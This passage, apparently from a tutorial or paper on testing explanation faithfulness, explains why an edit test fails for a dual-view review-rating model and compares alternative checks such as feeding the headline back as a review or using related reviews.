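| Edited explanation | a classifier that receives the explanation as input | no |
| Related reviews | similar reviews and an observer to predict the labels | yes |

The dual-view model of Chan and colleagues shows why the edit test doesn't work here. A tester could feed "bright, and they never tip over" into the decoder one word at a time, as in teacher forcing. This would change the decoder's hidden states and might change the label from the summary view. But the final label comes from the source view, which doesn't receive the headline, so it would stay at 3 whatever the tester wrote. Every headline would therefore fail the test, even one that correctly describes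 what led to the label.

The edit test suits text-first models and language models that can read an explanation before answering. For a parallel model, using the headline as a review is the simplest addition to a plain agreement check, since it takes one extra run of the classifier. Related reviews take more work, but they can also expose a phrase model whose headline happens to contain the phrase. If the headline were "my complaint is they tip over", the phrase model would give it 3 stars and pass the headline test. It would still give 3 stars to the review from the customer whose only complaint was not having bought two sets.
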